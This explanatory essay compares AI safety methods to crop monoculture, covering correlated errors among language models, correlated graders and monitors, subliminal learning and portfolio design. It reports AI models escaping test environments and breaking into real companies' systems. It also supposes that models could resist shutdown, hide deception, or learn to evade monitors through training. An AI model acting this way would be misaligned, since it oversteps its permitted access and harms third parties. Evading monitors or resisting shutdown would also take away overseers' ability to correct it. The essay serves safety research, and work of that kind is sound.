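*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer on questions that both get wrong. It left out other questions because two accurate models agree on most questions by being right. The data came from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. Stanford's HELM had 71 models and 14,042 questions, and a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, had 349 models and 12,032 questions.

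Each HELM question has three wrong answers, so two models that picked among them at random would choose the same one a third of the time. When both models were wrong, the average pair chose the same answer 60 percent of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent expected by chance.

A Google model called text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer, palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of the questions they both missed, which made up about 22 percent of the test. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. The match suggests a common origin but does not prove one. Either way, a customer who used one model to check the other would have learned almost nothing, like a farmer who buys the same cultivar under two names.

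Shared components explain some of the overlap. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer raised a pair of models' rate of identical mistakes by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. If both models were unusually accurate (one standard deviation above average), the rate rose by about 5 points. On HELM, sharing a developer raised the rate by only about 2 points, while high accuracy raised it by about 13. Accurate models from rival developers can therefore make very similar mistakes, and knowing which components they share would not be enough to predict this.

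Goel and colleagues found the same tendency with a different measure. They started from an existing index of how far two models' right and wrong answers coincide beyond chance:

*k* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two independent models that are each right 90 percent of the time would both be right on 81 percent of questions and both wrong on 1 percent, so their expected agreement is 82 percent. If they actually agree on 91 percent, *k* is 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this index to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to take account of how confident the models are. They then sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and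 in a preliminary analysis even a quite different architecture did not seem to eliminate it.

Both studies used models that are now old, so their results do not show whether the trend has continued. If it has, current models make even more similar mistakes.

### Traits hidden in training data

Developers also train new models on text that older models wrote, which could pass on a flaw. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported a case of this, which they called subliminal learning. For example, they instructed a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. After training on the numbers alone, a "student" built on the same base model sometimes named cats as its favourite animal. The numbers contained no visible reference to cats, so an ordinary filter could not have removed the trait.

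Later work weakens the strong case for subliminal learning as a hidden shared component. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with open models and 10,000 number lists per trait. LoRA is a cheap training method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on. The trait transferred best when the add-on was neither very small nor very large, and it did not transfer when they trained the whole model.

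The transfer also depended on the standing instructions given to the student. At the most effective add-on size, a model that named wolves 9 percent of the time before training named them 50 percent of the time afterwards if the test used the same standing instructions as the training. With no instructions, it named them only 13 percent of the time. A flaw would probably need a more reliable way of spreading than this to become industry-wide. This is uncertain because Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in models they trained through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI does not publish how that service works.

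### Models that grade and monitor other models

Developers increasingly use one model to score another's answers, both to give feedback during training and to run tests that would take people too long. The main risk is that the grader will approve mistakes it would make itself.

Kim and colleagues found this on both leaderboards. They chose the most accurate model from each company or model family as a grader and used its answers as the answer key. This inflated the scores of models weaker than the grader, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the grader had made the same mistake. It also lowered the scores of stronger models, whose correct answers counted as wrong when they differed from the key. The inflation was often worst for models from the grader's own company.

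Using a grader from another company removes the most obvious bias, but the grader can still favor models that make mistakes similar to its own. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade written answers to 8,707 difficult questions without an answer key, and compared the grades with results on a multiple-choice version of the same questions. All nine gave higher marks to models that made similar mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models judged a smaller Qwen model right 71 percent of the time and one of Meta's Llama models right 67 percent of the time, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51 percent to 41 percent.

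A panel of graders seems like a natural solution. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested how much a panel adds, using both open models and frontier ones. In their main panel of ten, the average correlation between two graders' errors was 0.21. That sounds small, but with *N* graders and an average correlation ρ, a standard formula for the equivalent number of independent graders is

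*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

which gives 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5. Adding graders with the same correlation helps less and less. Even a thousand of them would be worth fewer than five independent ones, because the total can never exceed 1/ρ. In up to 28 percent of their comparisons between systems, treating the graders as independent made one system look significantly better when a proper calculation did not.

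A different type of grader may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with "decision models", a cheaper and faster kind of judge, on work that human raters had already scored. The two kinds of model matched each other's scores more closely than they matched the human scores. The language models also made nearly all of the errors that one decision model had made with high confidence. Shared training could explain this, but so could unwritten scoring conventions that the human raters followed, and the data could not separate the two explanations. The study covered only two decision models.

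All of these results concern graders that work separately. AI agents that see one another's answers can do worse, because the rest may adopt one agent's error. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* calls this conformity bias and distinguishes it from "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. Monoculture collapse resembles a susceptibility inherited by every plant in a crop, while conformity bias resembles an infection spreading from plant to plant.

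Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer can have people or another model read it for signs of trouble. If the written reasoning stops reflecting what determines the model's behaviour, every monitor that reads it loses its evidence at once, so adding more monitors does not protect against this failure. Training could cause this by penalising alarming text without changing the behaviour behind it. Dung and Mai raise a similar concern about representation engineering, which might teach a model to hide deception if developers use it during training. They left monitoring out of their comparison, but considered it promising because it works so differently from the techniques they compared.

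### How much agreement is too much?

The studies of shared mistakes assume some standard of what independent models would do, and the results depend heavily on that standard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show this by reanalysing the same two leaderboards. (Nikhil Garg is also one of the authors of the study by Kim and colleagues.)

Their main objection is that some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models each get 20 percent of the questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both should be wrong on 4 percent. But suppose half the questions are so easy that neither model misses any, and each model independently misses 40 percent of the hard half. Both will then be wrong on 8 percent of the test, twice the expected figure, although they share nothing that causes the errors.

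Jo and colleagues allowed for this with a method that educational testers use to analyse exams. It estimates the probability that model *j* answers question *i* correctly as

Φ(*a*ᵢθⱼ + *d*ᵢ)

where θⱼ is the model's ability, *d*ᵢ is how easy the question is, *a*ᵢ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the total into a probability. They fitted the formula once with every question equally easy and once with *d*ᵢ free to vary. On HELM, most of the apparent excess agreement vanished in the second version, and some pairs of models even agreed slightly less than expected.

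But the method has to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, which can hide a real monoculture. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, which presumably have a lot in common, they found almost no excess agreement, because a question that all the models miss just looks hard. As they added models from other companies, some of which answered those questions correctly, the similarity among OpenAI's models reappeared. The same happened with 40 closely related models that predicted people's incomes.

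They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement, so there is no neutral test of whether models agree too much. An analyst has to decide which causes of agreement to treat as normal, then check whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable choices.

Jo and colleagues cannot tell whether the models on the HELM leaderboard show little monoculture or are too alike to reveal it. The models on the Hugging Face leaderboard fell into two clusters, which did not match accuracy or subject knowledge but largely matched who had built the models and how. Jo and colleagues regard this as evidence of some real monoculture.

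The objection matters a great deal for finding the cause of a shared failure, but less for estimating the danger. In the example above, both models are wrong on the same 8 percent of questions, whatever the reason. If the questions were dangerous actions that two monitors had to catch, 8 percent would get past both, and an engineer who had assumed 4 percent would have underestimated the risk by half. Similarly, the panel of ten graders provides less evidence than ten independent graders would, even if hard cases cause all of the correlation.

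The remedy depends on the cause. If a common component produces the errors, replacing it in some systems should help, as normal cytoplasm did in corn. If the cases are hard for every existing model, swapping one model for another may achieve nothing, as genetic variety did not save the American chestnut. "Hard" here means hard for the models in the comparison, and some of the same cases might be easy for a person or an ordinary program with fixed rules.

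### One test supplier, several developers

In the summer of 2026, a component shared by several AI companies failed, but it was a test environment, not part of the models. Irregular, a Tel Aviv security firm, builds simulated networks where developers can measure how well their models carry out cyberattacks. Some of these networks were connected to the real internet when they should have been isolated.

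On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that this prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic began reading transcripts on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and had found three incidents by 24 July. It told Irregular and the three affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. Seed producers responded far more slowly to the warnings from the Philippines and Wisconsin.

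Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that advised clients on the disclosure, cautioned that two cases in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. On 5 August, however, Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access during a test, and that the model had exploited a weakness in another company's service. *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) quotes an Irregular spokesperson who called this the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. Meta, Anthropic and Irregular gave compatible accounts, so the common cause is well established for Meta and Anthropic.

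OpenAI probably belongs in the group too, through a separate incident. Engadget's *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* says OpenAI had reported that its models reached the internet because of the same testing partner, and that the Hugging Face break-in was a different matter. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, also lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and reports that Irregular described their cases as the same issue. The evidence on OpenAI is thinner because it comes mainly from these press accounts, which do not entirely match. Engadget says only that OpenAI's models got online, while Martin says models from all three companies compromised real systems.

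Nobody outside Irregular seems to know whether there were more cases. The company declined to tell Martin whether other clients were affected. The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) notes that Irregular's post-mortem of 14 August gave no total.

The incidents resemble the corn blight in that one mistake by a common supplier exposed all the developers, even though their models, staff and training differed. The fault was also easy to miss. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found break-ins in six, or about one in 23,500. A developer that had checked a few hundred runs would very likely have found none.

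A corn plant with Texas cytoplasm was sensitive to the toxin whatever its other genes were. The three models in Anthropic's tests, by contrast, each behaved differently once there was evidence that the targets were real, according to Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*. The open connection gave every model the opportunity to do harm, but what happened next depended partly on the model. Anthropic had also switched off the monitoring and misuse filters that it normally uses with the public versions, so the models had their safety training but few other safeguards.

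A shared supplier does make repairs easier. Irregular could correct its networks for every client at once, and it soon said that no issues remained open and that it would publish advice on running such tests safely. The workshop on US Air Force computers had recommended standard software for a similar reason, but in Irregular's case the experts' own set-up was the mistake. If developers come to depend on one common testing framework, such as the voluntary one that the White House was discussing with them in August, they will also share any gaps in it.

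### What could play the part of the fungus?

Like Texas cytoplasm, a shared weakness in AI does damage only when something exploits or exposes it, and there are at least three possibilities.

One counterpart to a crop disease is people who attack models. They try many prompts, keep the ones that produce forbidden answers and share them, so successful attacks spread somewhat like a new race of fungus. Dung and Mai point out that models are still vulnerable to some of these "jailbreaks" despite enormous efforts to prevent them. Unlike a fungus, attackers can deliberately target the safeguard that most companies use, as they do with popular software. Defenders can also respond faster than farmers could in 1970, because a company that runs its own model can change it for every user within a day, even in the middle of an outbreak. Companies can't do this for models that people have downloaded,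 so old copies stay in use, as Sonalika wheat did in India.

Training itself is a second possibility, and its mechanism is the closest to natural selection. If raters consistently overlook one kind of flaw, RLHF favours answers that contain it, even if no one intends this, much as a uniform field favours a fungus that can overcome the crop's one defence. But in a crop the pathogen evolves while the plant stays the same, whereas RLHF changes the system that the developer is trying to make safe. Nothing has to spread between companies either, so quarantine, the usual first response to a plant disease, would be useless.

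The last possibility is rising capability, which can expose an assumption that all the methods share. RLHF may stop working once tasks are too hard for people to judge. Weak-to-strong generalisation and AI feedback could fail if a new model is suddenly much more capable than its supervisor. Similarly, Cavendish bananas resisted race 1 of Panama disease but not tropical race 4. Capability differs from a new pathogen, however, because developers create it deliberately, can test for it at each stage, and can decide to wait. It is more like the environment in the disease triangle, a condition that allows a weakness to cause damage.

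Rising capability may also make AI models more alike in how they fail, whereas crop diseases do not make crops more uniform. Race T benefited from the uniformity of corn but did not add to it. If Goel and colleagues are right that better models make more similar mistakes, each advance could both weaken the assumptions behind the safety methods and leave fewer models that fail differently. This trend is far from certain, because the baseline objection applies to it as well. The Irregular incidents illustrate the more immediate danger of rising capability. An open internet connection in a test environment would have mattered much less a few years earlier, when the models being tested could not have broken into anything.

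## Designing a portfolio of AI safety methods

Breeders and governments tried to protect crops by recording what farmers grew, combining resistance genes in one plant, growing different cultivars near one another and keeping others in reserve. AI developers could do much the same with their safety methods. Some of these ideas already have advocates in AI, while others are only inferences from what happened to crops.

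Dung and Mai argue for combining safeguards that fail under different conditions and for keeping alternative methods in reserve. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announces a $7.5 million grant to outside researchers, similarly calls for "uncorrelated work" in case today's main methods stop working on more capable models.

| Crop practice | Counterpart in AI safety | Who argues for it in AI |
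|---|---|---|
| Recording the land planted with each cultivar and parent line | An inventory of shared models, data, graders and test suppliers | Inference from the crop record |
| Several resistance genes in one plant | Safeguards within one system that fail for different reasons | Dung and Mai |
| Different cultivars in one district | Different methods at different developers | Inference from the crop record |
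| Breeding reserves and seed banks | Tested alternatives that developers could switch to | Dung and Mai; OpenAI makes a broader case for varied research |

### An inventory of shared parts

For each widely used AI system, an inventory would list the base model, the main sources of training data, the models that graded its answers, the model behind each monitor and the firms that supplied its safety tests. Product names alone would not show which of these the systems share, just as counts of cultivars and inbred lines could not have shown how many corn hybrids shared the Texas cytoplasm.

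Developers would be reluctant to publish this information because it would show competitors how they work and attackers which part to study. A government institute could instead keep the list confidential and publish summaries, such as how many large developers depend on one test supplier. If a supplier found a fault, as Irregular did in 2026, the institute would know whom to warn. Someone would also have to keep the list up to date, which the US Department of Agriculture failed to do for crop varieties.

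An inventory can miss a shared weakness that does not come from any listed part, such as some of the shared mistakes Kim and colleagues found in models from rival developers. A more direct check is to give several safeguards the same dangerous cases and count how many get past all of them. This count is useful even when nobody can explain the overlap.

Researchers have to reason about the conditions in which methods that nobody has built yet would fail. Dung and Mai propose that anyone who analyses the limitations of a safety method should also ask how far other methods share them. This would take little extra work and would gradually build up a list of common failure conditions to go with the list of common parts.

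### Layers that fail for different reasons

Dung and Mai use a simple calculation to show how much it matters whether safeguards fail together. Suppose one safeguard fails 1 time in 100, and ten weaker safeguards each fail 1 time in 10. If the ten fail independently, all of them fail once in 10 billion times. If they always fail together, all of them fail 1 time in 10, which is ten times as often as the single stronger safeguard.

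Real safeguards fall between these extremes. Imagine a company that checks an AI agent's actions with three monitors, any of which can stop an action. It can buy three strong monitors that each miss 1 dangerous action in 100 but share a base model, or three weak ones that each miss 1 in 10 but work in different ways. If *p* is the miss rate of each monitor and *s* is the correlation between their misses, the simple model of a shared cause used earlier for five developers gives

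P(all three miss) = *sp* + (1 − *s*)*p*³

The table shows how many of 100,000 dangerous actions would get past all three.

| Correlation between monitors | Three strong monitors | Three weak monitors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 199 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 595 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 1,090 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 2,080 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 5,050 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

If both sets of monitors have the same correlation, the strong ones are better. The weak ones are better only if they are much less correlated. For example, strong monitors with a correlation of 0.2 let 200 actions through, and weak ones with a correlation of 0.01 let 199 through, so the two sets are almost equally good. The weak set is better when the strong set's correlation exceeds about 0.1 plus 9.9 times the weak set's correlation. If the weak monitors' correlation is above about 0.09, they are worse even than strong monitors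 that always fail together.

This condition is hard to meet. Three weak monitors as correlated as the ten AI graders that Hossain and colleagues studied (0.21) would let through about 2,200 actions. The figure is only a rough guide because grading answers differs from monitoring actions, but it suggests that buying monitors from different companies may not make them independent enough.

Mixing the two kinds of monitor works much better. Two strong monitors with a correlation of 0.2 let through 208 actions. Adding a third strong monitor reduces this only to 200, because most of the remaining actions exploit a weakness that the strong monitors share. If the company instead adds one weak monitor whose misses are independent of the others' misses, only 21 actions get through.

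The weak monitor is a better choice than the third strong one if it catches more than about 4 percent of the actions that the first two miss, even if it isn't fully independent. The company should therefore test candidate monitors on those missed actions instead of relying on their overall scores. Bean breeders similarly tested stored samples against the rust fungus itself.

Independent monitors cause more false alarms in total than monitors that make the same mistakes. If each of three monitors wrongly stops 1 percent of harmless actions, together they stop about 3 percent when their mistakes are independent and 1 percent when their mistakes are identical. Too many false alarms could lead staff to approve actions without reviewing them, and the monitors would then provide very little protection.

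Among training methods, Dung and Mai see the most promise in combining debate with representation engineering. Only one condition in their table could clearly make both fail, whereas RLHF and AI feedback share five such conditions. But researchers don't yet know whether debate and representation engineering are compatible, and Dung and Mai knew of no highly capable general model trained with debate.

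Some safeguards do not depend on training a model to behave well. *Our priority research areas*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes between stopping dangerous actions that an AI system attempts and designing systems that do not attempt them. A program that blocks an agent's internet access is an example of stopping attempted actions. It could still work if every training method failed, because it follows fixed rules and is not trained on the model's data. People can set it up wrongly, as the Irregular incidents showed, but that error is separate from a failure of training.

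Training against a monitor can teach a model to evade it, so developers have good reason to keep at least one detection method out of training. A developer under pressure to fix a problem would still be tempted to train on every signal it had.

### Should developers differ from one another?

Mixed fields can slow epidemics, but the advocates of varied research do not conclude from this that AI developers should also use different methods. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, was talking about research rather than product safeguards when she asked for "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches" in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

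If one failure anywhere could cause a catastrophe, using different methods at different developers creates more separate chances of such a failure. Each developer therefore needs the best combination of safety layers it can get, even if every other developer uses the same combination. For this kind of harm, diversity is more useful within each system than between companies.

It is still useful for a few developers to use different methods, partly because differences make faults easier to see. If every plant in the Wisconsin seed fields had carried Texas cytoplasm, Worf would have had no healthier rows to compare with the sick ones. A developer that trains a comparable model by another method gives researchers the same sort of comparison, even if the model is small and never released.

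Another reason is that companies may find it easier to withdraw a flawed system if customers have an alternative. Farmers planted susceptible corn again in 1971 because there was not enough resistant seed. If all the leading AI systems had the same flaw, governments and businesses that depended on them might likewise tolerate it for lack of an alternative. A developer whose system lacked the flaw could take over some of the work and might also help contain the damage.

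A small amount of variety could provide most of these benefits. In the best mix in Belgaid's fertiliser model, most farms used the most accurate adviser. The less proven AI method could also run on a weaker model or with limited access, so its failure would do less harm. Refuges for Bt crops are a poor precedent for requiring a small share of something different, because they work by letting insects from the refuge mate with resistant ones, and AI has no counterpart to that.

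### Methods in reserve

Duvick ranked breeding reserves by how soon farmers could use them, and safety methods can be ranked the same way. The first rank contains methods that developers already use, the second contains methods that researchers have tested on current models, and the third contains methods that exist mainly on paper. RLHF belongs to the first rank. According to Dung and Mai, researchers have demonstrated weak-to-strong generalisation on highly capable models, which puts it in at least the second. Iterated amplification had not reached the second rank when they wrote in October 2025, since they knew of no leading system trained with it.

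Dung and Mai give an example of when a reserve would help. AI systems trained with current methods may come to resist shutdown. If this became a serious problem, developers would want an alternative such as POST agents, which are designed to avoid such resistance. Developers could switch quickly only if someone had already tested the design on capable models and knew how much it reduced performance.

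The evidence for a safety method goes out of date, even though the written method does not die in storage as a seed does. A test on last year's model may be weak evidence about a much more capable one. To keep a method usable, somebody has to maintain its code, retain people who understand it and repeat the tests on each new generation of models.

This takes access as well as money. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) argues that debate and Constitutional AI, the company's version of AI feedback, can only work on large models. OpenAI acknowledges that independent researchers often struggle to do work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power. The people most likely to develop an unusual method may therefore be unable to test it properly unless a large developer lets them use its models.

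The time needed to switch depends on where the method fits into a system:

- A developer can replace a filter or monitor around a model without retraining the model.
- It can change methods such as RLHF by returning to the pretrained model and repeating the later stages, because most of a model's abilities come from pretraining.
- Debate and iterated amplification assume that a model learns its abilities and its good behaviour together, and Scientist AI would need new models trained from scratch, so a developer might have to start again.

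Keeping a copy of the pretrained model resembles keeping the fertile versions of corn lines. But the copy would not help if the fault arose in pretraining, as early deception might. A developer could also keep an older model with a good safety record to serve customers while repairing the new one, as Americans used stored corn after the blight. The older model would have to be free of the same fault.

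Methods that make a system less capable are the hardest to keep ready. Dung and Mai doubt that private companies would accept reduced capability to use Scientist AI or iterated amplification, because the companies would fear falling behind. They suggest publicly funded projects instead.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tried something like this, and its experience shows how an alternative can be overtaken before it is ready. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million programme to give AI systems mathematical guarantees of safety. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could be economically useful under such guarantees. ARIA hoped this would persuade people to deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that verified its behaviour.

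AI then advanced faster than the planners expected. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann explains that ARIA moved £18 million from developing machine-learning models to building verification tools. She also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme now concentrates on helping AI agents produce software and control systems with proofs of correctness, starting with cybersecurity. Breeders who cross a landrace with an elite line also risk conditions changing faster than they planned for.

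The tools could still be a valuable reserve because they fail for reasons that few other methods share. An AI may need enormous effort to find a proof, but a small, trusted program can check it with little computation. RLHF can't guarantee that judging an output is easier than producing it. People must still decide what to prove, since the checker would also accept a valid proof that a program does the wrong thing. Ammann notes that trust then depends on the specifications and assumptions.

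### What funders support

Anthropic's 2023 statement described a "portfolio approach", but it focused mainly on how difficult AI safety would be. In an optimistic scenario, existing methods such as RLHF would be largely sufficient. In an intermediate scenario, safety would require a major research effort. In a pessimistic scenario, safety would be impossible, so Anthropic would gather evidence of this and raise the alarm. The company supported several lines of research because it did not know which scenario was true.

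Anthropic did consider overlap in one important case. If its other methods produced a model that passed very hard tests, the company would need to know whether the model was safe or only pretending to be. It thought this would be nearly impossible to tell without interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model. This was a good reason to fund a different kind of method, but Anthropic did not estimate how often its methods would fail together.

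The Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched in July 2025, is the largest recent fund to describe itself in terms of variety. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries, a shortlist of 101 and total funding of £27 million, an average of about £450,000 for each of the first 60 projects. The winners include a study by economists of rules and incentives for AI systems, work at Stanford on making training more predictable, and Scientist AI.

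Assessors chose the shortlist for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the ability of the team. None of these criteria covers whether a method would fail for the same reasons as the others. Projects from different academic fields may well have different weaknesses, but an economist's method and a mathematician's could both depend on a model generalising safely from its training. Unsafe generalisation could defeat all but one of the techniques Dung and Mai examined.

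The fund may also be short-lived. In February 2026 the UK government said a second round would open that summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants. Like seed banks, reserves of safety methods need steady support, because a team that disbands may take its practical knowledge with it.

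Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* offered about $40 million in 2025 for research in 21 areas. The funder, now Coefficient Giving, acknowledged that the list favoured areas its evaluators knew. It tried to widen the range of methods in one area, research on the internal workings of models, by asking for alternatives to sparse autoencoders, the most popular tool for breaking a model's activity into recognisable features.

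Open Philanthropy also accepted that all the approaches under discussion might be inadequate for AI far more capable than people. Yet it set a high bar for entirely new approaches to that problem and encouraged applicants to choose other topics. Plant breeders do something similar when they cross proven lines and leave the landraces in the seed bank. Each grant or cross is often sensible, but together these choices can leave the whole field with few real alternatives.

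*The Science of Trustworthy AI*, Schmidt Sciences' 2026 research agenda, comes closest to asking about shared failures. One of its questions for applicants, who could receive up to $5 million for a project, is "Which oversight designs are robust to correlated errors across evaluators?" A good answer would help developers choose their layers, but the agenda does not test how the funder's own projects overlap.

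None of these programmes describes a way to measure that overlap. A funder could start by asking each applicant under what conditions their method would fail, then comparing the answers. The comparison would be imprecise, and applicants would have a reason to exaggerate how much their methods differ, but it might still show that most of a portfolio depends on one assumption.

The funders overlap too. Anthropic, OpenAI, Schmidt Sciences and ARIA all support the Alignment Project. Schmidt Sciences and ARIA also joined Google DeepMind and Google.org in a call for research on groups of AI agents, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*. Joint funds can make larger grants and save applicants time, but they also leave fewer people independently judging which unusual ideas deserve funding.

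### Automated researchers and common evaluators

Anthropic expected in 2023 that AI systems would assist with safety research. A developer can now run many copies of a model to propose experiments, write the code and review one another's results. This could greatly increase the amount of research, but the copies would have the same blind spots, so using more of them to check a result would add little. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* warns of this danger for groups of agents in general. There is little direct evidence yet about automated safety researchers, so applying the warning to them is an inference.

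A shared error in research could also spread further than a shared error in monitoring. A monitor that misses a dangerous action lets that action through, but a model that overlooks a kind of flaw while doing research may design methods that have it, write tests that miss it and approve the results. If the same model also develops the alternatives held in reserve, they will have the flaw too. Breeders would have the same problem if every line in their trials descended from one susceptible parent.

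Developers could plant known flaws in some experiments and measure how many the automated researchers find. They could also have people or a differently trained model repeat a sample of the work. Formal proofs would help where they are possible, because the program that checks them is not a language model. Each precaution slows research, so developers would probably want to concentrate them on results they will use to decide how to train or release the next model.

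Developers may also share outside evaluators. The AI Security Institute, for example, says it has priority access to top models. An evaluator that sees several companies' systems can notice a shared fault, much as university pathologists could compare seed from different companies. It can also develop expertise that no single developer would pay for. But if its tests have a gap, every developer's systems can pass with the same weakness, and developers may learn to satisfy the tests without making their systems safer.

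A second evaluator can help even if it is no better than the first. Suppose one excellent evaluator misses a serious flaw 1 time in 10, while two ordinary ones each miss it 1 time in 5 and either can stop a release. The two ordinary evaluators together are less likely to miss the flaw than the excellent one, as long as the correlation between their misses is below about 0.38. If they buy their test environments from one supplier, as three developers did from Irregular, the correlation could be much higher. A practical compromise would be for evaluators to share a set of basic tests and for each to add others that it designs separately and keeps secret.

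### The case for concentrating on the best method

The obvious objection to a portfolio is that AI safety has a limited number of researchers, so work on a second-rate method takes time away from the best one. A method also improves as more people use it and report its faults. Hedden and Raghavan make the related point that discrimination in hiring might be easier to detect and remove with a single shared algorithm than with a complicated mixture of algorithms. Rapid progress in AI strengthens the objection, since an alternative that needs five years of work may arrive too late, as ARIA's experience suggests.

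The example of the three strong monitors shows when the objection is right. With a correlation of 0.2, they miss 200 of every 100,000 dangerous actions. Halving each monitor's miss rate would reduce this to 100, provided the correlation stayed the same. Adding a weak but independent monitor would reduce it to 20, and the strong monitors' miss rates would have to fall to a tenth of their current level to match that. But if the new monitor caught only a tenth of what the others missed, 180 actions would still get through, and the company would do better to improve the monitors it had.

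Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often favour less correlated methods even when those methods fail more often. The example supports adding such a method as an extra layer, but not replacing good layers with several weak ones. It also assumes that the company knows how the monitors' failures overlap. Developers can measure this overlap for monitors they have built, but for a method that hasn't been built, they have only arguments about when it would fail.

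OpenAI's answer is to divide the work between large developers, who pursue methods that need their models and computing power, and outside researchers, who explore ideas that may not fit any company's plans. This takes few people away from the leading methods, because most mathematicians and economists who study AI safety would not otherwise have been improving RLHF. But when an outside idea looks promising, a developer must divert some of its own staff and computing time to test whether it works on a large model.
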